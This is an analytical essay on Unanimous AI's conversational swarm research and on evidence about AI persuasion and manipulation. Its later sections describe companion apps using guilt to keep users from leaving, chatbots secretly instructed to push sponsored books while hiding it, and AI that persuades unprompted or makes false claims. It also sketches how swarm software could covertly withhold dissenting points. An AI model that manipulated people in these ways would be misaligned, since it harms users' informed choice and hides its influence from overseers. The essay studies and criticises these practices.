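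One jar can't show that conversational swarms are usually more accurate, because a method with large errors will sometimes come close to the right number. The paper reports that the swarm beat the average individual with p < 0.001, but we can't infer from that how it would do on another jar. Rosenberg's 2025 chapter obscures this by describing "groups" with an "average estimation error" of 12%, as if there had been several trials.

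Rosenberg, Schumann and colleagues (2026) used more questions and a harder benchmark in *Conversational Forecasting Across Large Human Groups*. Groups of 25 to 30 fans forecast 50 professional basketball games against the spread, a handicap that bookmakers set to give each side roughly an even chance. The groups got 62% right, narrowly missing the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059). Their accuracy rose to 68% when the researchers excluded the 12 forecasts with the slowest conversation. Lively discussion may well be a sign that people know something, but unless the researchers chose this exclusion rule before seeing the results, they need to test it on new games.

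In *We've Been Busy*, Unanimous AI claims a "statistically significant" lead over the prediction market Polymarket, by 62% to 55%. But the paper's abstract gives p = 0.062 for its comparison with Polymarket, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

### What the brainstormers liked

The brainstorming study, which Unanimous AI ran with Carnegie Mellon University and published in 2025, compared Thinkscape with a single chat room. Two groups of about 75 people imagined that they worked for a company stuck with a large stock of traffic cones or toilet plungers, and had 12 minutes to think of new products to make from them. Each group worked on one object in a single chat room and the other on Thinkscape, in 15 rooms of five. The groups used the two methods in opposite orders, so the order shouldn't have favoured either method.

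Of the 147 people who completed a survey afterwards, 75% preferred Thinkscape overall. Between 66% and 88% chose it on each of the seven questions, including which method felt more productive and which produced better answers. More than 80% felt "more heard", according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Using Principles of Swarm Intelligence, Tepper Study Compared Platforms That Allow Brainstorming*.

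These are opinions about the ideas. The paper doesn't report how many ideas each method produced, and no judges rated their quality. People who enjoy a discussion may overrate the ideas that come out of it. The alternative was also easy to beat, since 75 people typing into one chat room doesn't work as a meeting. Still, feeling heard has some value even if the ideas are no better, because employees may be more willing to carry out a decision they had a say in.

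### Agents with something to add

Surrogate agents only pass on what people have said. In 2024 the company began testing contributor agents, which add facts or ideas of their own. The first version, the Infobot, answered questions about baseball statistics while groups of 25 fans picked fantasy baseball teams. Teams scored slightly higher in the sessions with Infobots, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, according to the abstract of *Conversational Swarms of Humans and AI Agents enable Hybrid Collaborative Decision-making*, reproduced by The Living Library. Still, 85% of participants agreed that the Infobot's information had made their decisions stronger.

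Unanimous AI (2026) also gave the figure as 85% in a press release that May. In August, when it launched contributor agents as a product called (Co)agents, Unanimous AI (2026) gave 87% for the same survey, as does Rosenberg's 2025 chapter. The difference is small. The August release's choice of evidence is more misleading, because it reports that people thought the agents had helped but omits that their scores hadn't clearly improved.

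A trial published in November 2026 was much better designed. In *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings*, Schumann, Bader and colleagues (2026) had teams of four or five fans forecast 34 baseball games. For half the questions, the teams predicted the winner and the margin. For the other half, they predicted whether total runs would be above or below the bookmakers' line. On each question, a random half of the teams had a contributor agent named Scout, which followed the chat, searched the internet when it detected a gap in what people knew, and posted what it found without being asked. The two halves swapped for the next question. This design compares teams on the same games, and nobody forecasts the same question twice.

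The software turned each team's discussion into a forecast $a$ between −2 and +2, and placed the actual result $c$ on the same scale. The error was the distance between them:

$$\text{error} = |a - c|$$

For example, a team that leaned slightly toward the home side might have a forecast of 0.4. If the home side won by two runs, the result would count as 1 and the error would be 0.6.

Scout cut the average error by 0.22, or 25%, when teams picked winners (p = 0.006). Teams with Scout picked the right winner 76.4% of the time, compared with 60.0% without it. Scout had no detectable effect on the error in predictions of total runs, which was 0.11 higher with the agent (p = 0.48).

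Schumann and colleagues suggest that contributor agents help people who already have some skill at a task and do little for people who are guessing. That may be right, but a significant result on one task and a non-significant result on another don't show that the effect differs between them. An interaction test, which directly checks whether the gap between the two effects (here 0.33) is larger than chance would produce, fell just short of significance (p = 0.059). There is therefore fairly good evidence that Scout helped teams pick winners, but only weak evidence about when such agents help. Several teams also forecast each game, so the result is based on about 17 games for each type of question.

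The trial tested an AI research assistant in a small meeting, not the links between rooms. It had no condition in which an AI forecast the games alone, and Scout may have had enough information to forecast them more accurately without the fans.

### Products and customers

One type of (Co)agent searches a company's own data, another searches the internet, and a third suggests original ideas. In the same month, Unanimous AI (2026) announced Hyperlingual, which lets up to 250 people hold one discussion in several languages. In a demonstration, 114 people on five continents debated the effects of AI in seven languages. On December 2 the company announced a version of Thinkscape for whole workforces (*"Thinkscape All-Hands" Allows HR Leaders to Do the Impossible*, 2026). The company often describes the possible group size as unlimited, but the largest group in the accuracy studies was the 241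 people in the gumball study.

In May 2026 the company won a one-year contract from AFWERX, the innovation arm of the US Department of the Air Force, to build Hyperchat AI into Microsoft Teams. The company also lists the Department of Energy, the United Nations, large corporations and hedge funds among the users of its platforms. This customer list shows demand for better large meetings, but it is weak evidence about the platforms' accuracy.

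### Is this the safest path?

Unanimous AI also presents its technology as a way to make the future of AI safer, and says in *We Amplify Team Intelligence* that it believes collective superintelligence is "the safest path for society".

In his 2025 chapter, Rosenberg expects that AI agents will soon seem smarter than most employees and that managers will be tempted to leave important decisions to them. He argues that this would be dangerous because those decisions depend on human values and interests as well as knowledge. If a group of people and AI agents could deliberate together and outperform any of its members, human or AI, managers would have less reason to hand decisions over. This worry is realistic and, unlike the arrival mind argument, doesn't require an AI with a will of its own.

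The proposal rests on the assumption that linked groups can keep up with AI. In its May 2026 release, the company says that people who averaged an IQ of 100 scored 128 when Hyperchat AI connected them, and that each group outperformed every one of its members. It calls this the first published example of a real-time collective superintelligence. A group can meet that description and still reason far less well than an AI. The company also places 128 at the 97th percentile, which means that about three people in a hundred do as well alone.

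Of the studies above, only the gumball trial compared a conversational swarm with an AI model, GPT-4, which is now far behind the best models. Sports forecasting may be a fairer contest. Models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic lost money betting on a simulated season of English football, according to Ars Technica's *AI models are terrible at betting on soccer* (2026). But that was in April, newer models may do better, and most human gamblers lose money too.

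Adding contributor agents doesn't solve the problem by itself. A mixed group can beat its AI members only if the people can tell when the AI is wrong. If they overrule it when it is right, the group does worse than the AI alone. If they always accept its answer, they have left the decision to it.

Human control also depends on the surrogate agents. Language models select the points from each room's discussion and reword them for other rooms, and the software routes them. Unanimous AI says that everything its (Co)agents contribute is visible and open to challenge. But people can't challenge a point that never reached their room, or easily notice that a surrogate agent has weakened a colleague's argument.

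Even a perfectly faithful system would express its participants' values, which may not be good for everyone else. A tobacco company's staff, for example, could use a conversational swarm to sell more cigarettes. A swarm also would not stop another company from building the kind of AI that Rosenberg fears. It would have to be good enough for organizations to choose it over handing decisions to AI, even though it needs dozens of people to be free at the same time and AI agents can work day and night.

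A convincing test would give the same new questions to a conversational swarm and to several alternatives, with similar time and access to information.

| Alternative to the swarm | What it would mean if the swarm did better |
|---|---|
| Separate rooms of five, with their answers averaged | Linking the rooms helps |
| One person working with a current AI model | Involving many people is worth the trouble |
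| A current AI model alone | Handing the decision to that model would cost accuracy |
| Several AI agents debating one another | The people add something that more AI would not |

The researchers should also have the contributor agents make some plausible mistakes, to see whether the groups catch them. And they would need to repeat the test as new models come out, because AI is improving much faster than people are.

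Even if AI were more accurate than people, there would still be a case for asking people. An AI can't settle whether a town should spend its money on a new clinic or a new school just by knowing more, because the answer depends partly on what the residents want. Conversational swarms could be a good way to find out, even if they aren't superintelligent.

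## What experiments, products and laws show about AI manipulation

Rosenberg's warning about conversational AI combines several claims that researchers can test separately. He expects AI to be unusually persuasive because it talks with people, has data about them, reads their emotions as they react, has a human voice and face, and learns over the years what works on each person. The evidence is strong for conversation and weaker for the other factors. There seems to be no trial of an AI that learns how to persuade someone over months or years.

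Most of the experiments measure persuasion, which isn't always manipulation. Changing someone's mind with accurate, relevant evidence is fair. Manipulation bypasses a person's judgment, for example through false claims, a hidden sponsor or guilt.

### Conversation and volume

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of whether chatting with an AI persuades people more than reading a message it wrote. The study covered 76,977 British adults, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale before and after a chat with an AI that argued for it. Others read a 200-word message by the same AI instead. Chatting with GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points more than reading its message, or 41% more. For GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.60 points, or 52%. A month later,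 36% to 42% of the effect of the GPT-4o chats remained.

So conversation does persuade better than a short fixed message. But this doesn't show that the feedback loop is the reason, because the chats lasted nine minutes on average and could cover far more than a 200-word message. Of the eight strategies the researchers compared, telling the AI to supply facts and evidence worked best. "Deep canvassing", which relies on drawing out the other person's experiences, did worse than simply telling the AI to be persuasive. If reacting to the listener were the main source of AI's persuasive power, we might have expected deep canvassing to do better.

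Experiments against human experts also suggest that the volume of text matters. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI models competed with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who had researched the issues and could win up to £1,000. The AI moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did. It still won after 43 of the debaters had spent eight hours practising against it and studying what it would have said in their place. The AI normally wrote about 300 words almost instantly. It lost its lead only when the researchers limited it to human length and speed, with about 50 words per message and a minute and a half between messages, and it then tied with the coached debaters.

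This contradicts the people who told Rosenberg that AI wouldn't persuade as well as humans, at least in text. But he expected AI to win by being more perceptive, and his 2023 paper compared social media campaigns to buckshot and conversational agents to "heat seeking missiles". So far, AI's advantage over human experts seems to come more from volume than from perceptiveness. Volume doesn't fully explain AI's persuasiveness, though, because the slowed-down AI still moved people by nearly ten points.

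AI can also change what people do. In the same series of experiments, people chatted with an AI or a professional fundraiser and could then give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the fundraisers by 7 pence, compared with an unrelated chat. The AI's effect on political attitudes fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and its effect on donations was undetectable after four and a half months. A single chat may therefore matter much less than an assistant that someone talks to every day.

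Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested chatbots during real election campaigns. According to *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, about six minutes with a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale. That was roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. In Canada and Poland, the shifts were about 10 points. But Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, and voters in a real campaign may not know this.

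### Personal data and live sensing

The best-known evidence that personal data makes AI more persuasive comes from Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*. They had 820 people debate either another person or GPT-4, and gave some debaters personal information about their opponents. With this information, GPT-4 had 81.7% higher odds than a human debater of moving its opponent toward its side. Without it, the increase was 21.3%, which chance could easily explain. According to *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), the version published in Nature Human Behaviour in 2025 had 900 participants, and the increase with personal information was 81.2%.

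An 81.7% rise in the odds is much less than an 81.7% rise in the chance of success. The figure also compares GPT-4 with people, so it doesn't measure the effect of giving GPT-4 personal data. Dividing 1.817 by 1.213, the odds ratio for GPT-4 without that data, gives a better estimate of this effect, a rise of about half in GPT-4's odds. The estimate is rough because each group had only 150 debates.

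The much larger 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalization added an average of 0.43 points, and no method added more than one. The researchers put people's opinions and reasons into the AI's instructions, and also trained models on data that included age, gender and party. This is good evidence that a short profile does little to make a political argument more persuasive. It is weaker evidence about shopping, or about an assistant with access to years of someone's messages showing that they are lonely or in debt.

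Live sensing of emotion is the most distinctive part of Rosenberg's model, and its main trial had only 24 participants. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had people in virtual reality headsets argue with a GPT-4 Turbo chatbot. In half of the conversations, the chatbot received their heart rate and pupil size, which such headsets can collect without the wearer noticing. Before people knew about the sensing, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it received these signals and 2.33 when it didn't. Across all the conversations, people moved toward the chatbot's view 53% of the time with sensing and 26% without.

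Those are large differences, but the sensors may not have caused them. Turning sensing off removed both the sensor data and the chatbot's instructions to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone. The instructions alone may have made the chatbot more assertive, and it did ask fewer questions when sensing was on. To separate the two effects, researchers could give every chatbot the same instructions but feed half of them another person's heartbeat. If the real signals matter, the chatbots given the wrong heartbeat should persuade less.

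*Aura* (2026) describes a system that reads seven emotions from a webcam and adjusts a chatbot's replies to them, so the technology for this feedback loop already exists. No trial has yet shown whether reading a user's emotions makes an AI more persuasive than reading their words alone.

### Voices, faces and long acquaintance

In one experiment, an animated character like Rosenberg's virtual spokespeople influenced shopping choices more than a text chatbot did. In *Whale You Go Green?*, Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026) randomly assigned 576 Americans to talk about sustainability with one of four animated characters (a beluga whale, Greta Thunberg, Emma Watson or an unnamed woman), to use a text chatbot, or to have no conversation. Everyone then chose between products with more and less packaging in a simulated shop. People who talked to the unnamed woman picked an average of 0.40 more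 low-packaging products out of four than those who used the chatbot. The chatbot had no detectable effect, and the whale and the celebrities weren't significantly more effective than the unnamed woman.

The trial collected no donations, and none of the characters made people more willing to donate to a climate cause. The characters also spoke and listened, so the trial can't separate the effect of a face from that of a voice. *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (2026) describes a tool that could separate them by adding or removing the face while keeping the voice and replies the same.

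Spoken AI can change opinions. In *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), 616 people in the UK either talked aloud with GPT-4o about feminism or recorded their own views. GPT-4o moved opinions by 0.96 points on an 11-point scale when it argued that feminism hadn't gone far enough, and by 0.38 when it argued that feminism had gone too far. With no assigned position, it still moved people 0.37 points toward "not far enough". In Rosenberg's diagram, a sponsor has to set the goal, but here GPT-4o shifted opinions without being told to. The study had no text version, so we can't tell whether speech made GPT-4o more persuasive.

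Rosenberg fears that an AI will keep records of what works on each person, but this is the least tested part of his argument. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, 992 people discussed their relationships with an AI for five days. The AI remembered earlier chats with some people, used a survey about others and had no information about the rest. People's sense of closeness to the AI changed mainly because they kept using it, not because of what it knew about them. But the study was short, and the AI wasn't trying to sell them anything. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) followed 770 Italians through four weekly conversations, but didn't compare an AI that remembered earlier conversations with one that didn't.

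*MERIT* (2026) describes a system that stores "what works, for whom, and why" over years of attempts to persuade the same user. We can't use experiments on short profiles to predict how well this would work, because a record of someone's past responses is more direct evidence of what persuades them than their age or party.

### False claims and hidden sponsors

Several of these experiments also checked whether the AI's claims were accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues found that when one version of GPT-4o was instructed to use lots of facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Telling another model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. The false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims.

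In the 2026 experiments with debaters, people's suspicion that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false. A careless false claim misleads someone as much as a deliberate one, so these chats partly kept people from making an informed judgment, even though nobody designed them to.

The clearest test of deliberate manipulation is a shopping experiment. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book to keep. The researchers secretly picked a fifth of the books at random as "sponsored" and promoted them in five ways.

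| How the shop promoted sponsored books | People who chose one |
|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% |

The most informative comparison is between the second and third rows, because the shop looked the same in both and the main change was the chatbot's instructions. Only 22% of people in the third group noticed any bias. Hiding the sales pitch made it less effective, but it still worked much better than placing the books first, and even fewer people noticed the bias.

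The chatbots did this without a face, a heart-rate monitor or years of records. The labels also helped less than they would need to for Rosenberg's disclosure rules to work. Sales were 5.7 points lower with labels, a drop that could be due to chance, and more than half of the people who saw labels still chose a sponsored book. This supports his later preference for banning conversational advertising rather than labelling it. However, someone choosing a free novel has little reason to resist a suggestion, and people might be more careful about a mortgage.

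### What companies have put on sale

Companies have strong reasons to put advertising in chatbots, which are expensive to run. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. It labelled them, put them below the answers and said they wouldn't influence what ChatGPT wrote. If OpenAI keeps to that, ChatGPT's advertising is closer to the second row of the table than to the third, and should do much less to change people's choices. But outsiders can't easily check, because, as Salvi and colleagues point out, auditing such a system requires access to its objectives and logs.

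In December 2025 Meta started using people's chats with its AI assistant to choose the posts and advertisements they see on Facebook and Instagram, though not in the EU or the UK. This practice uses what people tell an AI to influence them later, but it doesn't involve an agent arguing for a sponsor.

Companion apps, which offer an artificial friend or partner, come closer to Rosenberg's loop. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School examined 1,200 farewells on six popular apps. In more than a third, the companion responded with a tactic such as inducing guilt, hinting that the user would miss something, or ignoring the goodbye. In experiments, such tactics made people stay for up to 14 times as long after saying goodbye, mostly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment.

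The goal here is more time in the app, the measurement is the user's attempt to leave, and the influence is an emotional appeal. The loop is crude, but it is manipulative in the ordinary sense because guilt gives the user no good reason to stay. The same tactics also made people more likely to want to quit the app. One of the six apps didn't use them, so companies can sell companions without them.

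Meta sells Ray-Ban glasses with a camera, microphones and an AI assistant, and in September 2025 it added a model with a small display in one lens. Much of the hardware for Rosenberg's whispering adviser therefore exists. There seems to be no published trial of persuasion through AI glasses, and no public evidence that Meta's glasses deliver sales pitches.

### What the law covers

In 2023 Rosenberg complained that the EU's planned AI Act overlooked conversational AI. The final Act partly addresses his complaint. Since February 2025 it has banned AI, including chatbots, that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. But the ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

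The Act would probably allow the book-selling chatbot, because buying an unwanted novel isn't significant harm. Its preamble also says that common and lawful advertising practices aren't in themselves harmful manipulation. The Act is therefore much narrower than Rosenberg's proposed ban on persuasive feedback loops, which doesn't require proof of harm. Other EU consumer law requires sellers to disclose paid promotion, but the book trial suggests that disclosure has limited effect.

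The Act restricts some emotion tracking. It bans AI that infers emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, and elsewhere it requires whoever uses such a system to tell the people exposed to it. These rules cover only emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a face or voice, so they don't apply to a chatbot that infers from what someone types that they are upset.

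American states have concentrated on companion chatbots. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they aren't talking to a human. California's law, which took effect in January 2026, imposes similar duties and adds protections for children, including a reminder every three hours to take a break. An earlier draft would also have restricted unpredictable rewards that keep people using an app, but legislators removed that provision.

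These laws deal with urgent dangers, but neither includes the main rules Rosenberg wants, which are a ban on persuasive feedback loops and a requirement that companions disclose who is paying for their advice. Reminding users that a companion is artificial also does little about guilt, because most of them already know.

### Rosenberg's own agents

Rosenberg's 2023 paper cites his own patent application of June 2005, "Methods and Apparatus for Conversational Advertising". It has the number of a provisional application, which reserves a filing date but can't become a patent by itself. He saw the commercial potential of conversational advertising 18 years before he asked regulators to limit it. His early interest doesn't weaken his warning, since people who design a technology are often the first to see how others could abuse it, and he cites the application openly.

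Like the manipulative agent in Rosenberg's diagram, his company's current agents follow a conversation, respond to what people say and try to affect what happens next.

| Part of the loop | Manipulative agent | Unanimous AI's agents |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Words, tone of voice, face | Surrogate agents read messages, and the software estimates how strongly each person supports each option. Contributor agents follow text, voice or video meetings |
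| Goal | The sponsor's preferred conclusion | To spread people's points between rooms, or to fill gaps in what they know |
| Error | How far the user is from that conclusion | None, because there is no preset conclusion |
| Influence | The argument most likely to work | A point from another room, or a new fact or idea |
| Memory | What has persuaded this user before | No such record in the company's published designs |

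The most important difference is that the system has no goal of moving the group toward a particular answer, so it hasn't failed if the group rejects an agent's suggestion. Unanimous AI (2026) also says that every contribution from its contributor agents is visible, attributed to the agent, auditable and open to challenge, and that people make the final decision. These safeguards meet Rosenberg's demand for openness better than a chatbot with a hidden sponsor does.

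Unanimous AI's own product could still break Rosenberg's January 2026 rule, which allows persuasion only at the user's request and for medical, health or educational purposes. The company says its contributor agents challenge assumptions in business meetings, where a manager may have switched them on without asking everyone else. Whether that breaks the rule depends on when challenging an assumption becomes persuasion.

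The safeguards also don't cover points that never reach a room. In the earlier hospital example, the managers might already have decided to move blood tests a week earlier. If someone changed the software's goal from challenging each room to raising support for earlier tests, the software could pass on every argument in favour and hold back the technician's warning that the laboratory is full on Mondays. Every message would be a real colleague's opinion, so nobody would see anything false to object to.

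There is no evidence that Unanimous AI does this, but its software already has the sensor and the means of influence, so it would need only a new goal. The company could make such misuse easier to catch by publishing its rules for choosing points and letting outside auditors see the points the software didn't pass on.
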